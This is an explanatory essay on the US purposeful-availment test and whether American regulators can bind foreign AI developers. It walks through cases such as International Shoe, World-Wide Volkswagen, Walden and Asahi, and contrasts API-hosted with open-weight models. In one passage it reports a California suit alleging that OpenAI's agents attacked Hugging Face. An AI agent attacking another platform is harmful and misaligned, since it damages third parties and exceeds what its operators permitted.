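# Foreseeable use of an AI model and a regulator's power over its foreign developer: the purposeful-availment test

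## What it means for a regulator to have power over a foreign developer

In United States law, a court can bind an outsider only if the outsider has deliberately made contact with the place where the court sits. This requirement, called purposeful availment, is part of the law of personal jurisdiction, a court's power to bind a particular person or company, and it comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The forum is the state or country whose court or regulator claims the power. Government bodies have to meet the requirement, as do injured customers who sue.

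The requirement is harder to apply to AI developers. A company in Paris or Hangzhou can have thousands of American users without having an office or employees in the United States. The company could usually have predicted that use, which makes it legally "foreseeable" even if the company didn't want it. Judges have mostly decided the legal effect of foreseeable use in cases about cars, machines and websites. Those decisions matter to any American regulator that wants to investigate, fine or restrain a developer abroad.

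### Three separate powers

When people say that a regulator "has jurisdiction" over a company, they may mean any of three things. A country has power to prescribe when it can apply its law to someone's conduct. It has power to adjudicate, which includes personal jurisdiction, when it can subject someone to its courts or administrative tribunals. It has power to enforce when it can compel people to obey or punish them if they don't. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) takes this list from the Restatement (Third) of the Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary of American law on the subject.

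Suppose a state passes a law that requires every developer whose model its residents use to report serious accidents. The law's text clearly covers a developer in Seoul. The developer reports nothing, and the state attorney general sues. A judge must then decide whether the developer has to answer the suit in that state, and the purposeful-availment test applies to that question. If the judge says no, the state could lose on the first motion even though its statute covers the developer. If the judge says yes and imposes a fine, the fine may still go unpaid because the developer has no bank account or equipment in the country.

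The difference between these powers mattered in a late-1970s investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair competition and consumer deception. The FTC was investigating the fiberglass insulation industry and wanted documents from Saint-Gobain, a French holding company. It sent four copies of the same subpoena. One went by registered mail to the Paris headquarters, and the others to the New York office of the company's delegate, the home of the delegate's daughter, and a Washington lawyer who represented the company in a related matter. The French Embassy protested the mailing to Paris. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Compagnie De Saint-Gobain-Pont-a-Mousson* (1980), the D.C. Circuit threw out the order enforcing the subpoena.

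That federal appeals court accepted that the FTC could investigate foreign companies whose conduct harms American commerce. But because a subpoena carries a threat of punishment, mailing one into France amounted to using American power on French soil, which Congress had not authorised. In an illustration the opinion borrows from an earlier Restatement, a country may order a citizen who lives abroad to come home for military service, but it may not act against him on the other country's territory when he refuses. A country's rules often apply abroad, while enforcement "by and large continues to be strictly territorial".

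Saint-Gobain had conceded personal jurisdiction, so purposeful availment did not decide the case. The court noted that another company might not concede it. Even if a statute allowed service by mail, a foreign recipient could object on due-process grounds if it lacked "minimum contacts" with the United States, the ties the Constitution requires between a defendant and the forum.

By then, Congress had authorized the FTC, under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, to serve civil investigative demands on recipients outside the country. These are formal orders to produce documents or answer questions. The same provision gives the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. power over those recipients only as far as constitutional due process allows.

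### Where a regulator meets the test

A regulator can write rules, open an investigation, publish its findings and send demands without going to a judge. A company with nothing in the country can ignore most of this until a court steps in. The FTC's procedure is typical. If the recipient of a demand refuses to comply, the agency petitions a federal district court for an order, and only disobeying the court's order counts as contempt. The FTC can also issue a cease-and-desist order after its own internal hearing but, as the D.C. Circuit described the process, the courts' coercive power applies only once that order is final.

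The purposeful-availment test applies when a regulator sues for penalties, seeks an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), or asks a judge to enforce a subpoena. A regulator may try to enforce a subpoena before it knows whether anyone has broken the law.

A regulator does not need to prove deliberate contact when it sues a developer in the developer's home state. California's attorney general served OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and asks for binding orders and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging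 Face hack*, reported that the attorney general wants a judge to make the company change its practices, which California needs a court to do.

A month earlier, eight other attorneys general had sued the same company over its marketing of ChatGPT as safe, each in their own state's courts, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. A state other than OpenAI's home state has to connect the company's conduct to that state. When the parent company is foreign, that question can take years to settle. In April 2026, North Carolina's attorney general urged the state's highest court to keep jurisdiction over TikTok's parent in a suit claiming that TikTok is addictive to young users (Santoni, 2026, *AG Urges NC Justices To Keep Jurisdiction Over TikTok Suit*).

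### General and specific jurisdiction

Where a company is at home matters because there are two kinds of personal jurisdiction. General jurisdiction is power over a company for any claim, even one unrelated to the forum. Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected with what the company did in or toward the forum.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *International Shoe Co. v. State of Washington* (1945) arose when Washington's unemployment office demanded contributions from a shoe manufacturer based in St. Louis. The company had no office or stock in Washington, but eleven to thirteen of its salesmen lived there, worked on commission and showed buyers sample shoes. The Court ruled separately that the company had to answer in Washington's courts and that the state could levy the charge. On the first question, it held that a company outside a state can be sued there only if it has "certain minimum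 contacts" with the state, such that the lawsuit is consistent with fair play. The salesmen's work met this test because it was systematic and continuous and the debt arose from it.

The Court wrote that the test depends on the quality and nature of the company's activity, not on a numerical measure. It also noted that some earlier courts had found a company's operations in a state so substantial that people could sue it there over unrelated dealings. Later decisions narrowed this basis for suit, called general jurisdiction, which now normally exists only where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters. If a developer is incorporated and headquartered abroad, an American court can therefore exercise only specific jurisdiction over it, unless it consents.

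Thirteen years later, in *Hanson v. Denckla* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state gains power over an outsider only when the outsider, through its own conduct, "purposefully avails itself of the privilege of conducting activities" there. Dora Donner had set up a trust with a Delaware trust company while she lived in Pennsylvania. She later moved to Florida and died there, and her family fought over $400,000 of the money. The trust company had no office in Florida and had sought no business there, though it had sent Mrs. Donner her income and received instructions from her. The Court held that Florida could not bind the company, because a customer's decision to move did not count as the company's own conduct.

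Justice Black argued in dissent that Florida's courts had power over the Delaware trustee because Mrs. Donner had signed the disputed document in Florida and the trustee was little more than a custodian of her money. In 2011, an opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the majority's "purposefully avails" wording as the general rule for when a court's power is lawful.

*Hanson* also distinguishes the power to prescribe law from the power to adjudicate. Florida may have had good grounds to apply its own trust law to the dispute, but that did not give its courts jurisdiction over the trustee: "The issue is personal jurisdiction, not choice of law." Because Florida lacked jurisdiction, Delaware was free to disregard the Florida judgment.

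### The three steps of specific jurisdiction

Courts now usually apply a three-step test for specific jurisdiction, and *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Terraform Labs Pte Ltd* (2022) shows how a regulator can meet it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, was investigating digital assets linked to a blockchain project called the Mirror Protocol. It had subpoenas handed to Do Kwon, the chief executive of Terraform Labs, while he was in New York. Terraform was a Singapore company and Kwon lived in South Korea, and both argued that they had too little contact with the United States. The Second Circuit ruled against them.

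The first step is purposeful availment, which requires that the defendant took up the privilege of doing business in the forum or, in the version some courts use for wrongs such as privacy or copyright violations, purposefully directed its conduct there. Terraform promoted its assets to American consumers, kept employees in the United States, and signed contracts with American firms, including a $200,000 deal with a trading platform. It also told a prospective American partner that 15% of the protocol's users were in the country.

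Next, the claim must arise out of or relate to those contacts, a requirement called relatedness. The SEC met this requirement easily because the promotion, the staff and the contracts all concerned the assets under investigation. A regulator investigating how a company handles chat logs could not rely in the same way on the company's purchase of American office furniture, for example.

The last step is to decide whether jurisdiction would be reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court listed the factors in *World-Wide Volkswagen* (1980), where it also held that foreseeable use alone does not create jurisdiction. Judges look first at the burden on the defendant. They can weigh against it the forum's interest in the dispute, the plaintiff's interest in effective relief, the efficient working of the courts, and policies that the states share. A regulator enforcing its own statute should usually do well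 on these factors. But the Court said that neither a strong forum interest nor a convenient courtroom can make up for missing contacts, so a government's need to act cannot satisfy the first step.

It is uncertain how far *Terraform* helps with AI developers. The user figure is the contact that looks most like foreseeable use, but it came alongside marketing, staff and contracts, so the ruling doesn't show whether a known share of American users would be enough by itself. The ruling is also a summary order, which does not bind later courts. The judges counted contacts with the whole country, which Rule 4(k)(2), a federal procedural rule, also allows for many foreign defendants. A state attorney general in a state court normally has to show contacts with that state.

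The order shows how early the question of a regulator's power arises. The court enforced the subpoenas without deciding whether Terraform's assets were securities, and therefore whether the statute applied to them. A day later, the SEC said in *Terraform Labs Pte Ltd. and Do Kwon* (2022) that it had not yet concluded that anyone had violated the securities laws.

### Two ways a model crosses a border

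Step one depends entirely on what the defendant did, and AI developers do two quite different things when they make a model available abroad.

Some developers keep the model on computers they control and let people use it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The user's request travels to those computers, the model runs there, and the answer travels back. A developer that sells this service normally has customers open accounts and pay, so it holds their names, billing addresses and records of use. It can also estimate a user's location from their internet address. This information can be wrong or incomplete, because users can disguise their location or get access through a reseller. Still, the developer can close an account or refuse service to a whole country, which is called geoblocking, and it continues to make these choices for as long as the service runs.

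Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numerical settings a model learned in training) so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, tells businesses that a main attraction is privacy, because they don't have to send their prompts and data to an outside provider. This also means the developer doesn't see them. Whoever runs the model has to handle access control, monitoring, security and safeguards against harmful content.

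After the download, the developer knows almost nothing about how the model is used and has almost no control over it. It may have a count of downloads, and perhaps some idea of where they came from if it runs the download site itself. Its licence may forbid certain uses, and Cooley found that such terms are increasingly customised, but the developer cannot tell from the terms who is breaking them. The developer mostly makes its choices at the start, when it decides whether to publish, on what site and under what terms. Some firms also host other people's open-weight models and sell access to them, so an American customer may have an account with a host that the developer has never dealt with. Many of the leading open-weight models come from outside the United States, a good number of them from China, so American regulators face this problem in practice.

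This comparison uses two hypothetical companies. Both are incorporated and headquartered abroad and have no office in the United States, so no American court has general jurisdiction over either.

Company A offers its model through an API. Customers open accounts and pay for what they use. Company A can see that some of them have American billing addresses, and it can end access for any of them.

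Company B trains a model of similar ability and posts the weights on a public site as a free download. It runs no service. A clinic in Ohio can download the model, alter it and use it without Company B learning that the clinic exists.

If an American judge ordered both companies to stop supplying users in the United States, Company A could comply the same afternoon. Company B could take down its page, but the clinic's copy would keep working.

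## Foreseeable use and deliberate contact

Company B could hardly deny that it foresaw users like the Ohio clinic, since anyone who puts a model on a public website can predict that people in the state will download it. Whether that foresight gives an Ohio court power over the company depends mostly on a 1980 case about a car fire.

### The Audi in Oklahoma

Harry and Kay Robinson bought a new Audi in 1976 from Seaway Volkswagen, a dealer in Massena, New York. The next year the family left New York for a new home in Arizona. As they drove through Oklahoma, another car hit the Audi from behind and started a fire that severely burned Kay Robinson and her two children. The Robinsons sued in an Oklahoma state court, blaming the design and position of the gas tank and fuel system. The defendants were Audi, the manufacturer; Volkswagen of America, the importer; World-Wide Volkswagen, the distributor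 for New York, New Jersey and Connecticut; and Seaway.

World-Wide and Seaway objected that they had no ties to Oklahoma. Neither sold, shipped or advertised anything there, and the Robinsons' lawyer conceded that there was no evidence that any other car they had sold had ever entered the state. The Oklahoma Supreme Court still let the suit go ahead. It reasoned that a car is mobile by design, so the sellers could foresee its use in Oklahoma. It also inferred from the value of the Audi that the sellers earned substantial income from cars that people sometimes drove there.

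In *World-Wide Volkswagen Corp. v. Woodson* (1980), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Oklahoma had no power over the two sellers. Justice White, writing for the majority, accepted that a buyer's trip to Oklahoma was foreseeable, but wrote that foreseeability alone had never been enough. The Delaware trust company in *Hanson* could have foreseen that its customer would move to Florida, and Florida still could not bind it. If foreseeable use were the test, a seller's "amenability to suit would travel with the chattel" (the movable property sold). A California tire retailer might have to defend itself in Pennsylvania after a blowout there, and a Florida soft-drink seller might have to do so in Alaska after an injury there.

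The Robinsons' lawyer tried to limit the foreseeability argument to cars, saying they are unusual because people buy them to travel. The majority saw no difference, for purposes of jurisdiction, between a car and any other movable thing. A regulator who argued that AI models are special because they spread so easily would probably get the same reply.

The Court still gave foreseeability a role, but the seller must be able to foresee being sued in a state, not just that its product will turn up there. The defendant's "conduct and connection" with the state must be such that "he should reasonably anticipate being haled into court there". Seaway could expect some of its customers to drive west, but it had done nothing in Oklahoma that would lead it to expect a lawsuit there.

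The Court drew the line there because a company that deliberately does business in a state has clear notice that people may sue it there. It can buy insurance, add the expected cost to its prices, or leave the state if the risk is too great. Seaway did no business in Oklahoma, so it could not avoid the risk by leaving.

The majority treated manufacturers and distributors differently. If one of them tries to serve a state's market, directly or through others, that state may hear a suit over a defective product that injures someone there. The Court also said that a state may assert jurisdiction over a company that puts its goods into the "stream of commerce", the chain from maker through distributors to buyers, expecting consumers in that state to buy them. Jurisdiction can therefore rest on a company's expectation that consumers will buy its product in the state, but not on its expectation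 that someone who bought the product elsewhere will visit.

The Robinsons also argued that the sellers profited from Oklahoma indirectly. They said that people pay for a car partly because they can drive it anywhere, and that a national network of Volkswagen service centers, some of them in Oklahoma, made such trips easier. The Court replied that income supports jurisdiction only if it comes from a real contact with the state. It called any extra money Seaway made because its cars could reach Oklahoma "far too attenuated a contact".

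The majority thought that the limits on jurisdiction protect the defendant's time and money and also keep each state from intruding on the sovereignty of the others. The Court has wavered on this second purpose. In 1985 it described the protection as ultimately a matter of individual liberty. Florey (2026) argues that personal jurisdiction has still remained linked to the territorial limits of state power, and that the Court recently reasserted this link with unexpected force in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*. If the limits served only to spare defendants hardship, a developer that could appear by video would have a weaker objection to a distant court.

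### The dissents

Justice Brennan thought the majority had focused too much on the sellers and too little on the rest of the case. The accident happened in Oklahoma, the Robinsons were in hospital there when they sued, essential witnesses and evidence were there, and the state had an interest in keeping its highways safe. He saw little real burden on the sellers, who both had insurance. He would have given weight to a serious obstacle, such as witnesses who could not travel, but he did not think that having to fly to a trial violated anyone's constitutional rights.

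He also disputed the majority's description of the sale, arguing that a car dealer not only foresees that its cars will move but intends its buyers to travel in them, and that part of what it sells is access to roads that Oklahoma and other states build and maintain. He compared the sellers to companies that had dumped pollutants into streams outside Ohio that flowed into Lake Erie. The Court had indicated that Ohio could put those companies on trial although they had done nothing inside the state. He saw no constitutional reason to distinguish goods that arrive through a distributor from goods that a customer brings in, when the dealer knew that the customer would do so.

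Brennan believed that the law had fallen behind the economy. Americans flew 450 million passenger-miles in 1945, when the Court decided *International Shoe*, and 179 billion in 1976. The majority noticed the same trend but concluded only that defending a distant suit had become easier, while Brennan concluded that a defendant should no longer have what he called a veto over a perfectly suitable court.

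Brennan's most awkward point for the majority, made in a footnote, is that a company cannot know whether its conduct will expose it to suit in a state until the courts have said what the rule is. If the Court had announced that foreseeable use is enough, Seaway would have had every reason to anticipate a suit in Oklahoma. Brennan was right that the phrase "reasonably anticipate" cannot, by itself, determine which rule a judge should adopt. The majority's test gets its content from the requirement that the defendant direct some conduct at the state.

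Brennan would still have required the plaintiff to show enough contact among the parties, the state and the dispute, and he said he might have voted the other way if the accident had happened outside Oklahoma.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, went less far. He agreed that one customer's chance decision to drive somewhere would not be enough, but he thought the sellers had acted deliberately by joining a national, even global, network for marketing and servicing cars for profit. World-Wide was one of only seven regional Audi distributors in the country, so he reasoned that it must have been virtually certain that some of its cars would travel in every contiguous state. Marshall accepted that businesses should be able to plan where they can be sued, but thought some activities may by their nature make suits in many places unavoidable.

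Blackmun's dissent covered only cars and professional car sellers. He thought foreseeable use in another state was "little different from foreseeable resale" there. He also wondered why the Robinsons were so determined to keep the two New York sellers in the case, since Audi and Volkswagen of America were still defendants in Oklahoma and could presumably pay.

### Whose conduct counts

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a contract in *Burger King Corp. v. Rudzewicz* in 1985. John Rudzewicz, a Michigan accountant, and a partner had taken on a 20-year franchise to run a Burger King restaurant in Michigan. When they fell behind on their payments, the company sued in Florida, where it was based, and won $228,875. Rudzewicz had apparently never been to Florida.

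In Burger King v. Rudzewicz, the franchisee lost his objection to the Florida court's jurisdiction. He had reached out to a Florida company and accepted years of close supervision from Miami, and the contract applied Florida law. The Supreme Court held that a person can make contact with a state without physically entering it, because so much business happens by mail and wire. But a contract with someone in the forum is not automatically enough. Judges have to look at the negotiations, the terms, the expected consequences and how the parties dealt with each other.

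Defendants also constantly quote *Burger King* for the rule that purposeful availment protects a company from being sued over "random", "fortuitous" or "attenuated" contacts, or over something that another person chose to do. Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, cited his own *World-Wide Volkswagen* dissent as an example of the argument that foreseeable injury in a state should sometimes be sufficient, and noted that the Court had consistently rejected that argument. Two justices still thought that he had gone too far, because Rudzewicz sold all his hamburgers in Michigan and had dealt mainly with Burger King's office there.

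Some defendants sell nothing in the forum but harm someone who lives there. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a libel suit by the entertainer Shirley Jones over a *National Enquirer* article alleging that she drank too heavily to do her job. She sued in California, where she lived and worked. The *Enquirer* accepted the California court's jurisdiction, but the reporter and the editor, who both worked in Florida, did not. They compared themselves to a welder in Florida who works on a boiler that later explodes in California. They argued that the welder may foresee where the boiler will go but has no control over his employer's sales and makes nothing from them.

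The justices unanimously rejected the comparison. Whatever the welder's position, the writer and editor were not accused of "mere untargeted negligence". Their story described a Californian's life in California and drew on California sources, and they knew she would suffer most of the harm there. The paper sold about 600,000 of its five million copies in California, almost twice as many as in any other state. The justices therefore concluded that the two had "expressly aimed" their conduct at California.

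Most complaints about AI models look more like the welder's case. A developer that carelessly trains a model that gives bad medical advice usually hasn't targeted anyone in particular. *Calder* fits better if a developer builds a product around the people of one state, or continues its conduct toward them after learning of the harm.

Some courts once read *Calder* to mean that harming someone the defendant knew to be from the forum was enough for jurisdiction. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014). Anthony Walden, a Georgia police officer working at Atlanta's airport, seized almost $97,000 in cash from two professional gamblers who were changing planes on their way to Las Vegas. They alleged that he later helped draft a false affidavit to justify keeping the money, while knowing that they had strong ties to Nevada. They got their cash back after about seven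 months and sued him in Nevada.

A federal appeals court let the affidavit claim proceed because Walden knew whom he was affecting and could foresee harm in Nevada. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Walden had never traveled to Nevada, contacted anyone there or sent anything there. The gamblers lacked their money in Nevada only because they wanted to use it there, and they would have lacked it equally in Mississippi. A court must look at the defendant's ties to the state itself, and ties to people who live there are not enough on their own.

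The Court distinguished *Calder* because libel requires that other people read the statement. The article damaged Jones's reputation because large numbers of Californians read it, so part of the wrong took place in California. When the gamblers warned that the ruling would protect online fraudsters, the Court answered in a footnote that it would "leave questions about virtual contacts for another day". An AI developer can cite *Walden* for the principle that knowledge alone is not contact, but the Court has not applied that principle to an internet service.

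### The argument that foreseeable use is enough

The strongest version of the contrary view borrows from the dissents, and from some of the reasons that the Court gave in *Burger King* for letting a state judge outsiders at all. Applied to AI, it has four premises:

1. The developer knows that people in the forum will use its model.
2. The developer profits from their use.
3. The developer can guard against the consequences.
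4. Unless local courts can act, people whom the model injures will have no practical remedy.

On this argument, if all four are true, it is fair to make the developer answer in the forum, whether or not it sought users there.

The premise about knowledge is usually true. Company A has billing addresses. Company B has only a prediction, but for a popular model it is about as safe as the one Marshall attributed to World-Wide. The Court, however, has already assumed this kind of knowledge and found it insufficient. The same point applies to the internet. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court*, the defendant had posted a program for defeating the copy protection on DVDs. A lower court thought California could hear the case because he knew that the posting would harm the film and computer industries there. The California Supreme Court reversed in 2002.

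A defendant's knowledge of its market in a state should count for more than its knowledge of where a particular person is from. Walden knew where two travelers came from, but this did not affect what he did to them. The *Enquirer*'s journalists knew that California was their paper's largest market, and the Court relied on that knowledge. A developer that can see thousands of accounts in Ohio is closer to the journalists than to Walden, though in the journalists' case the Court also relied on the article's subject and sources.

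Profit separates the two hypothetical companies more sharply. Company A takes money from customers in Ohio every month, a much closer link to the state than Seaway's New York sales had to Oklahoma. Company B receives nothing when the clinic downloads its weights. It may gain indirectly if free downloads build a reputation that helps it raise money or sell other services, but that resembles the collateral benefit the Court refused to count in *World-Wide Volkswagen*. Marshall thought profit mattered because a business can use the proceeds to insure itself and pay its lawyers. On that reasoning, the case for jurisdiction over the developer of a free release is weaker.

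A developer's ability to guard against the risk also depends on how it releases the model. Company A can buy insurance, raise its prices or close its Ohio accounts. Company B can do little except decide whether to publish. Lawyers already advise clients on this kind of planning. Mondaq's *Protecting Overseas Suppliers from US Courts* tells foreign manufacturers and component suppliers that their exposure depends on the connection they have formed with the consumer's state, and reports increasing signs that they can limit the risk. That advice is useful only because courts look at what the supplier chose to do. If every foreseeable use counted, a supplier would gain little by choosing its markets carefully.

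The premise about remedies has the most moral force, but it was false in the Robinsons' case, because they could still sue the manufacturer and the importer in Oklahoma. Someone hurt by an AI model may also have a local defendant, such as the clinic that installed it. Someone who uses a foreign chatbot directly may not have one, and few people can afford a lawsuit in Paris or Hangzhou. A regulator is often worse off, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

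The Court has taken this concern seriously but has not treated it as decisive. In *Calder* it said that a person injured in California need not go to Florida to sue those who knowingly caused the injury, and in *Burger King* it recognized a state's "manifest interest" in giving its residents a convenient court. Both statements concerned defendants who had already directed their conduct at the forum. In *Walden* it said more bluntly that the limits on jurisdiction principally protect the defendant's liberty, "not the convenience of plaintiffs or third parties". This rule leaves some injured people without a usable remedy, and the gamblers who sued in *Walden* made that complaint about crimes committed online.

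Some scholars think the concern should now prevail. Berman (2025), in *The Future of Jurisdiction*, argues that minimum contacts suited the era of cars and national industry, but that contact with a territory no longer captures what happens when anyone can reach consumers anywhere at any time. Brennan made a similar point about air travel. Kleven (2018) proposes more narrowly that, for wrongs committed over the internet, courts drop the express-aiming requirement and ask instead how technologically sophisticated the defendant is and how often it commits such wrongs. Neither proposal is the law, although the footnote in *Walden* leaves the Supreme Court room to adopt something like them.

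### Why a foreseeability test would exclude nobody

The main objection to the argument is that it would apply almost everywhere, because people in nearly every country can get a public model and its developer can foresee that some of them will. Suppose a graduate student in Tallinn adapts a small model to summarize legal documents and posts the weights for free, and a paralegal in Ohio relies on a bad summary and misses a deadline. The student had no more reason to foresee use in Ohio than in Oregon or Peru, so the foreseeability of that use cannot show a particular connection with Ohio.

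The student could also stay out of Ohio's courts only by keeping the model private. This consequence worried the majority in 1980, who wanted companies to be able to plan their conduct with some assurance about where they could be sued. A developer warned that it could be sued anywhere in the world can only choose whether to publish. American developers would face the same choice if other countries adopted the rule.

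Brennan's approach partly addresses this. He would have required the dispute to have a real connection with the forum, so the student would face a court in Ohio only if somebody was hurt there, and could still plead that defending the case was too burdensome. That would reduce the number of suits, but the student still could not tell in advance where they would come from. Kleven's factors would probably protect an occasional hobbyist better, but by asking about the defendant's skill and record instead of foreseeable use.

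The objection is much weaker against Company A. Company A decides whom to serve, so under a foreseeability test it could still avoid a place's courts by blocking users there. But a regulator suing Company A may not need such a test. It can argue that the company made deliberate contact with Ohio by knowingly taking money from customers there when it could have turned them away. Quoting its earlier decision in *Briskin v. Shopify*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2026) similarly said that an online company may be subject to suit if it knows, or should know, about its customer base in the forum and "exploits that base for commercial gain".

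### Foreseeing, knowing, profiting and seeking

Arguments about AI developers often conflate four different situations. If a lab in Seoul posts a model's weights and could guess that somebody in Ohio will run the model, the lab has only foreseen the use. Under *World-Wide Volkswagen*, that foresight alone does not give an Ohio court jurisdiction over the lab, however confident the guess.

A developer in Paris runs a free chatbot with no advertisements or paid version, and knows from its logs that the chatbot has 3,000 weekly users in Ohio. The developer's position is less certain than the Seoul lab's, because it still answers those users from its own computers and *Walden* left virtual contacts undecided. However, it lacks the commercial gain that the Ninth Circuit's wording requires.

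A developer that sends a salesperson to Ohio hospitals and tunes its model to the state's insurance forms is seeking Ohio's business, and it would struggle to contest jurisdiction over a claim about that model. Its contacts are all "volitional", the word used in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Personal Jurisdiction*.

Jurisdiction is harder to decide when a developer profits from a state's customers without seeking them. A developer in Singapore might charge the same price worldwide and collect monthly fees from 300 Ohio businesses that opened accounts without any approach from it. Unlike Seaway, the developer is paid by buyers in the forum state, and the *World-Wide Volkswagen* majority said that a company may be subject to suit where it expects consumers to buy its goods. Some justices have since wanted evidence that the seller targeted that particular state's market, and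 the disagreement split the Court in *Asahi* (1987) and again in *Nicastro* (2011).

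## The stream-of-commerce dispute

The stream-of-commerce passage in *World-Wide Volkswagen* concerns companies that expect consumers in a state to buy their goods, but no such company was contesting jurisdiction before the U.S. Supreme Court. Audi, the manufacturer, had never objected to the Oklahoma court, and the importer had dropped its objection. The passage was therefore dictum, a statement the Court did not need to decide the case. Later courts have relied on it anyway but disagree about what it requires. Some think a maker has done enough to be sued in a state if it knows its goods regularly sell there. Others require proof that the maker targeted that state.

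AI developers run into this dispute when they reach users through another company. A developer may license its model to an app maker, which builds it into a product and sells that product wherever it likes. The developer can then expect to have users in Ohio without having dealt with anyone there.

### The valve in the tire tube

On 23 September 1978, Gary Zurcher lost control of his Honda motorcycle on a California highway and hit a tractor. He was badly hurt, and his wife, Ruth Ann Moreno, who was riding with him, died. Zurcher blamed the crash on a sudden loss of air from the rear tire. He sued several parties, including Cheng Shin, the Taiwanese company that had made the tube. Cheng Shin demanded reimbursement from Asahi Metal, the Japanese company that had made the tube's valve assembly. Zurcher then settled, which left the California courts with a claim by a Taiwanese company against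 a Japanese one.

Asahi sold valves to Cheng Shin and delivered them in Taiwan. It sold 150,000 in 1978, 500,000 in each of the next two years, and 100,000 a year in 1981 and 1982. These sales made up 1.24% of Asahi's income in 1981 and 0.44% in 1982. Cheng Shin sold tubes throughout the world and said that about a fifth of its American sales were in California. A lawyer for Cheng Shin checked the tubes at one cycle shop in the county where the accident happened. Of roughly 115 tubes, 21 had valves with what appeared to be Asahi's trademark, and Cheng Shin had made 12 of those 21. A Cheng Shin manager swore that Asahi knew its valves would end up in California, but Asahi's president swore that the company had never contemplated that its sales in Taiwan would expose it to lawsuits in California.

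In *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a decision by California's highest court that had upheld jurisdiction over Asahi, a valve manufacturer. The California court accepted that Asahi had no office, agents or direct sales in the state and did not control the distribution system that took its valves there. It found jurisdiction anyway because Asahi knew some of its valves were going to California and benefited indirectly from the sales. All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed on the result, but no account of purposeful availment won five votes.

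Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices on this point, said that placing a product in the stream of commerce, "without more", is not an act directed at the forum, even if the maker knows the stream will carry it there. She required "additional conduct" that shows an intent to serve the state's market, such as designing the product for that market, advertising in the state, setting up channels for regular advice to customers there, or marketing through a distributor who has agreed to act as sales agent there. Asahi had done none of this. Courts call her approach "stream of commerce plus".

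Justice Brennan, also writing for four justices, did not require additional conduct. He defined the stream of commerce as "the regular and anticipated flow" of goods from factory to retail sale, not "unpredictable currents or eddies". He reasoned that a company that knows the final product is marketed in a state cannot be surprised by a lawsuit there. The company also benefits from the retail sales, and from the state laws that facilitate them, even if it does no business there directly. This became known as the "pure" stream-of-commerce test.

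Foreseeable use is not enough even under Brennan's test. In his *World-Wide Volkswagen* dissent, he had been willing to count a customer's predictable drive into another state toward jurisdiction. In *Asahi* he relied on the maker's awareness of regular sales, although he added in a footnote that *World-Wide Volkswagen* had rejected jurisdiction only for an isolated case of consumer use. A developer whose model reaches Ohio because its users move there would have a good defense under either *Asahi* test.

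Justice Stevens thought that the Court did not need to choose a test. Otherwise, he would have considered the volume, value and hazardous character of the goods. He would usually be inclined to find purposeful availment in regular deliveries of more than 100,000 units a year over several years, even for a standard product sold worldwide. Two of the justices who joined Brennan's opinion also joined Stevens's. Counting Stevens, five justices leaned toward finding that Asahi had enough contact with California, although Asahi won the case. Stevens's factors would make it easier to sue the developer of a model that advises on drug doses than the developer of one that suggests recipes, even if both sold equally well.

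### Why Asahi won

Asahi won because eight justices, all except Scalia, agreed that it would be unreasonable to make it defend the claim in California, whatever its contacts with the state. Asahi would have had to cross the Pacific and submit to a foreign legal system. Cheng Shin had only a slight interest in suing there, because it was not a California resident, its dealings with Asahi had taken place in Taiwan and Japan, and it had not shown that California was a more convenient place to sue.

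California argued that it needed to protect consumers by making foreign manufacturers meet its safety standards. The Court replied that the remaining dispute was mainly about reimbursement. Companies that sell finished products in California would still press Asahi for safe parts, because they are subject to the state's tort law. The Court also told judges to consider the policies of the other countries involved and the federal government's interest in foreign relations.

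The reasonableness ruling had a majority and therefore binds lower courts, but it helps few defendants. The Court said that once minimum contacts exist, the interests of the plaintiff and the forum will often justify even serious burdens on a foreign company. If Zurcher had sued Asahi directly, his interest in having a California court hear the case would have been much stronger than Cheng Shin's. An Ohio resident harmed by an AI model would have a similarly strong interest in suing its foreign developer in Ohio.

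### One machine in New Jersey

On 11 October 2001, a three-ton metal shear severed four fingers of Robert Nicastro's right hand at a scrap-metal business in Saddle Brook, New Jersey. J. McIntyre Machinery of Nottingham, England, made the machine. Its exclusive US distributor, an independent company in Ohio, sold the machine to Nicastro's employer, who first heard of it at a trade convention in Las Vegas. McIntyre's representatives attended the industry's convention every year from 1990 to 2005, but none of those conventions was in New Jersey. At most four of the company's machines, and perhaps only this one, had reached the state.

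New Jersey's highest court allowed Nicastro's suit, holding that a manufacturer can be sued in a state if it knows, or reasonably should know, that a nationwide distribution system might lead to sales there. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three in *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011), again without a majority opinion.

Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, thought the main question was whether a company's activities show an intention to submit to the state's power. Sending goods shows this only if the company has "targeted the forum", because a court's power comes from "the defendant's actions, not his expectations". He worried that under Brennan's rule the owner of a small Florida farm who sold crops to a large distributor could be sued in Alaska without ever leaving town. McIntyre had directed its sales efforts at the United States as a whole, and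 Kennedy found nothing directed at New Jersey.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Alito, agreed that McIntyre should win but refused to adopt Kennedy's rule. In his view, the Court's earlier decisions settled the case because none had found a single isolated sale sufficient for jurisdiction, even when the maker hoped for sales nationwide. Nicastro had shown no regular flow of sales into New Jersey and no special effort by McIntyre to sell there. He had not, for example, produced a list of New Jersey customers who regularly went to the trade shows.

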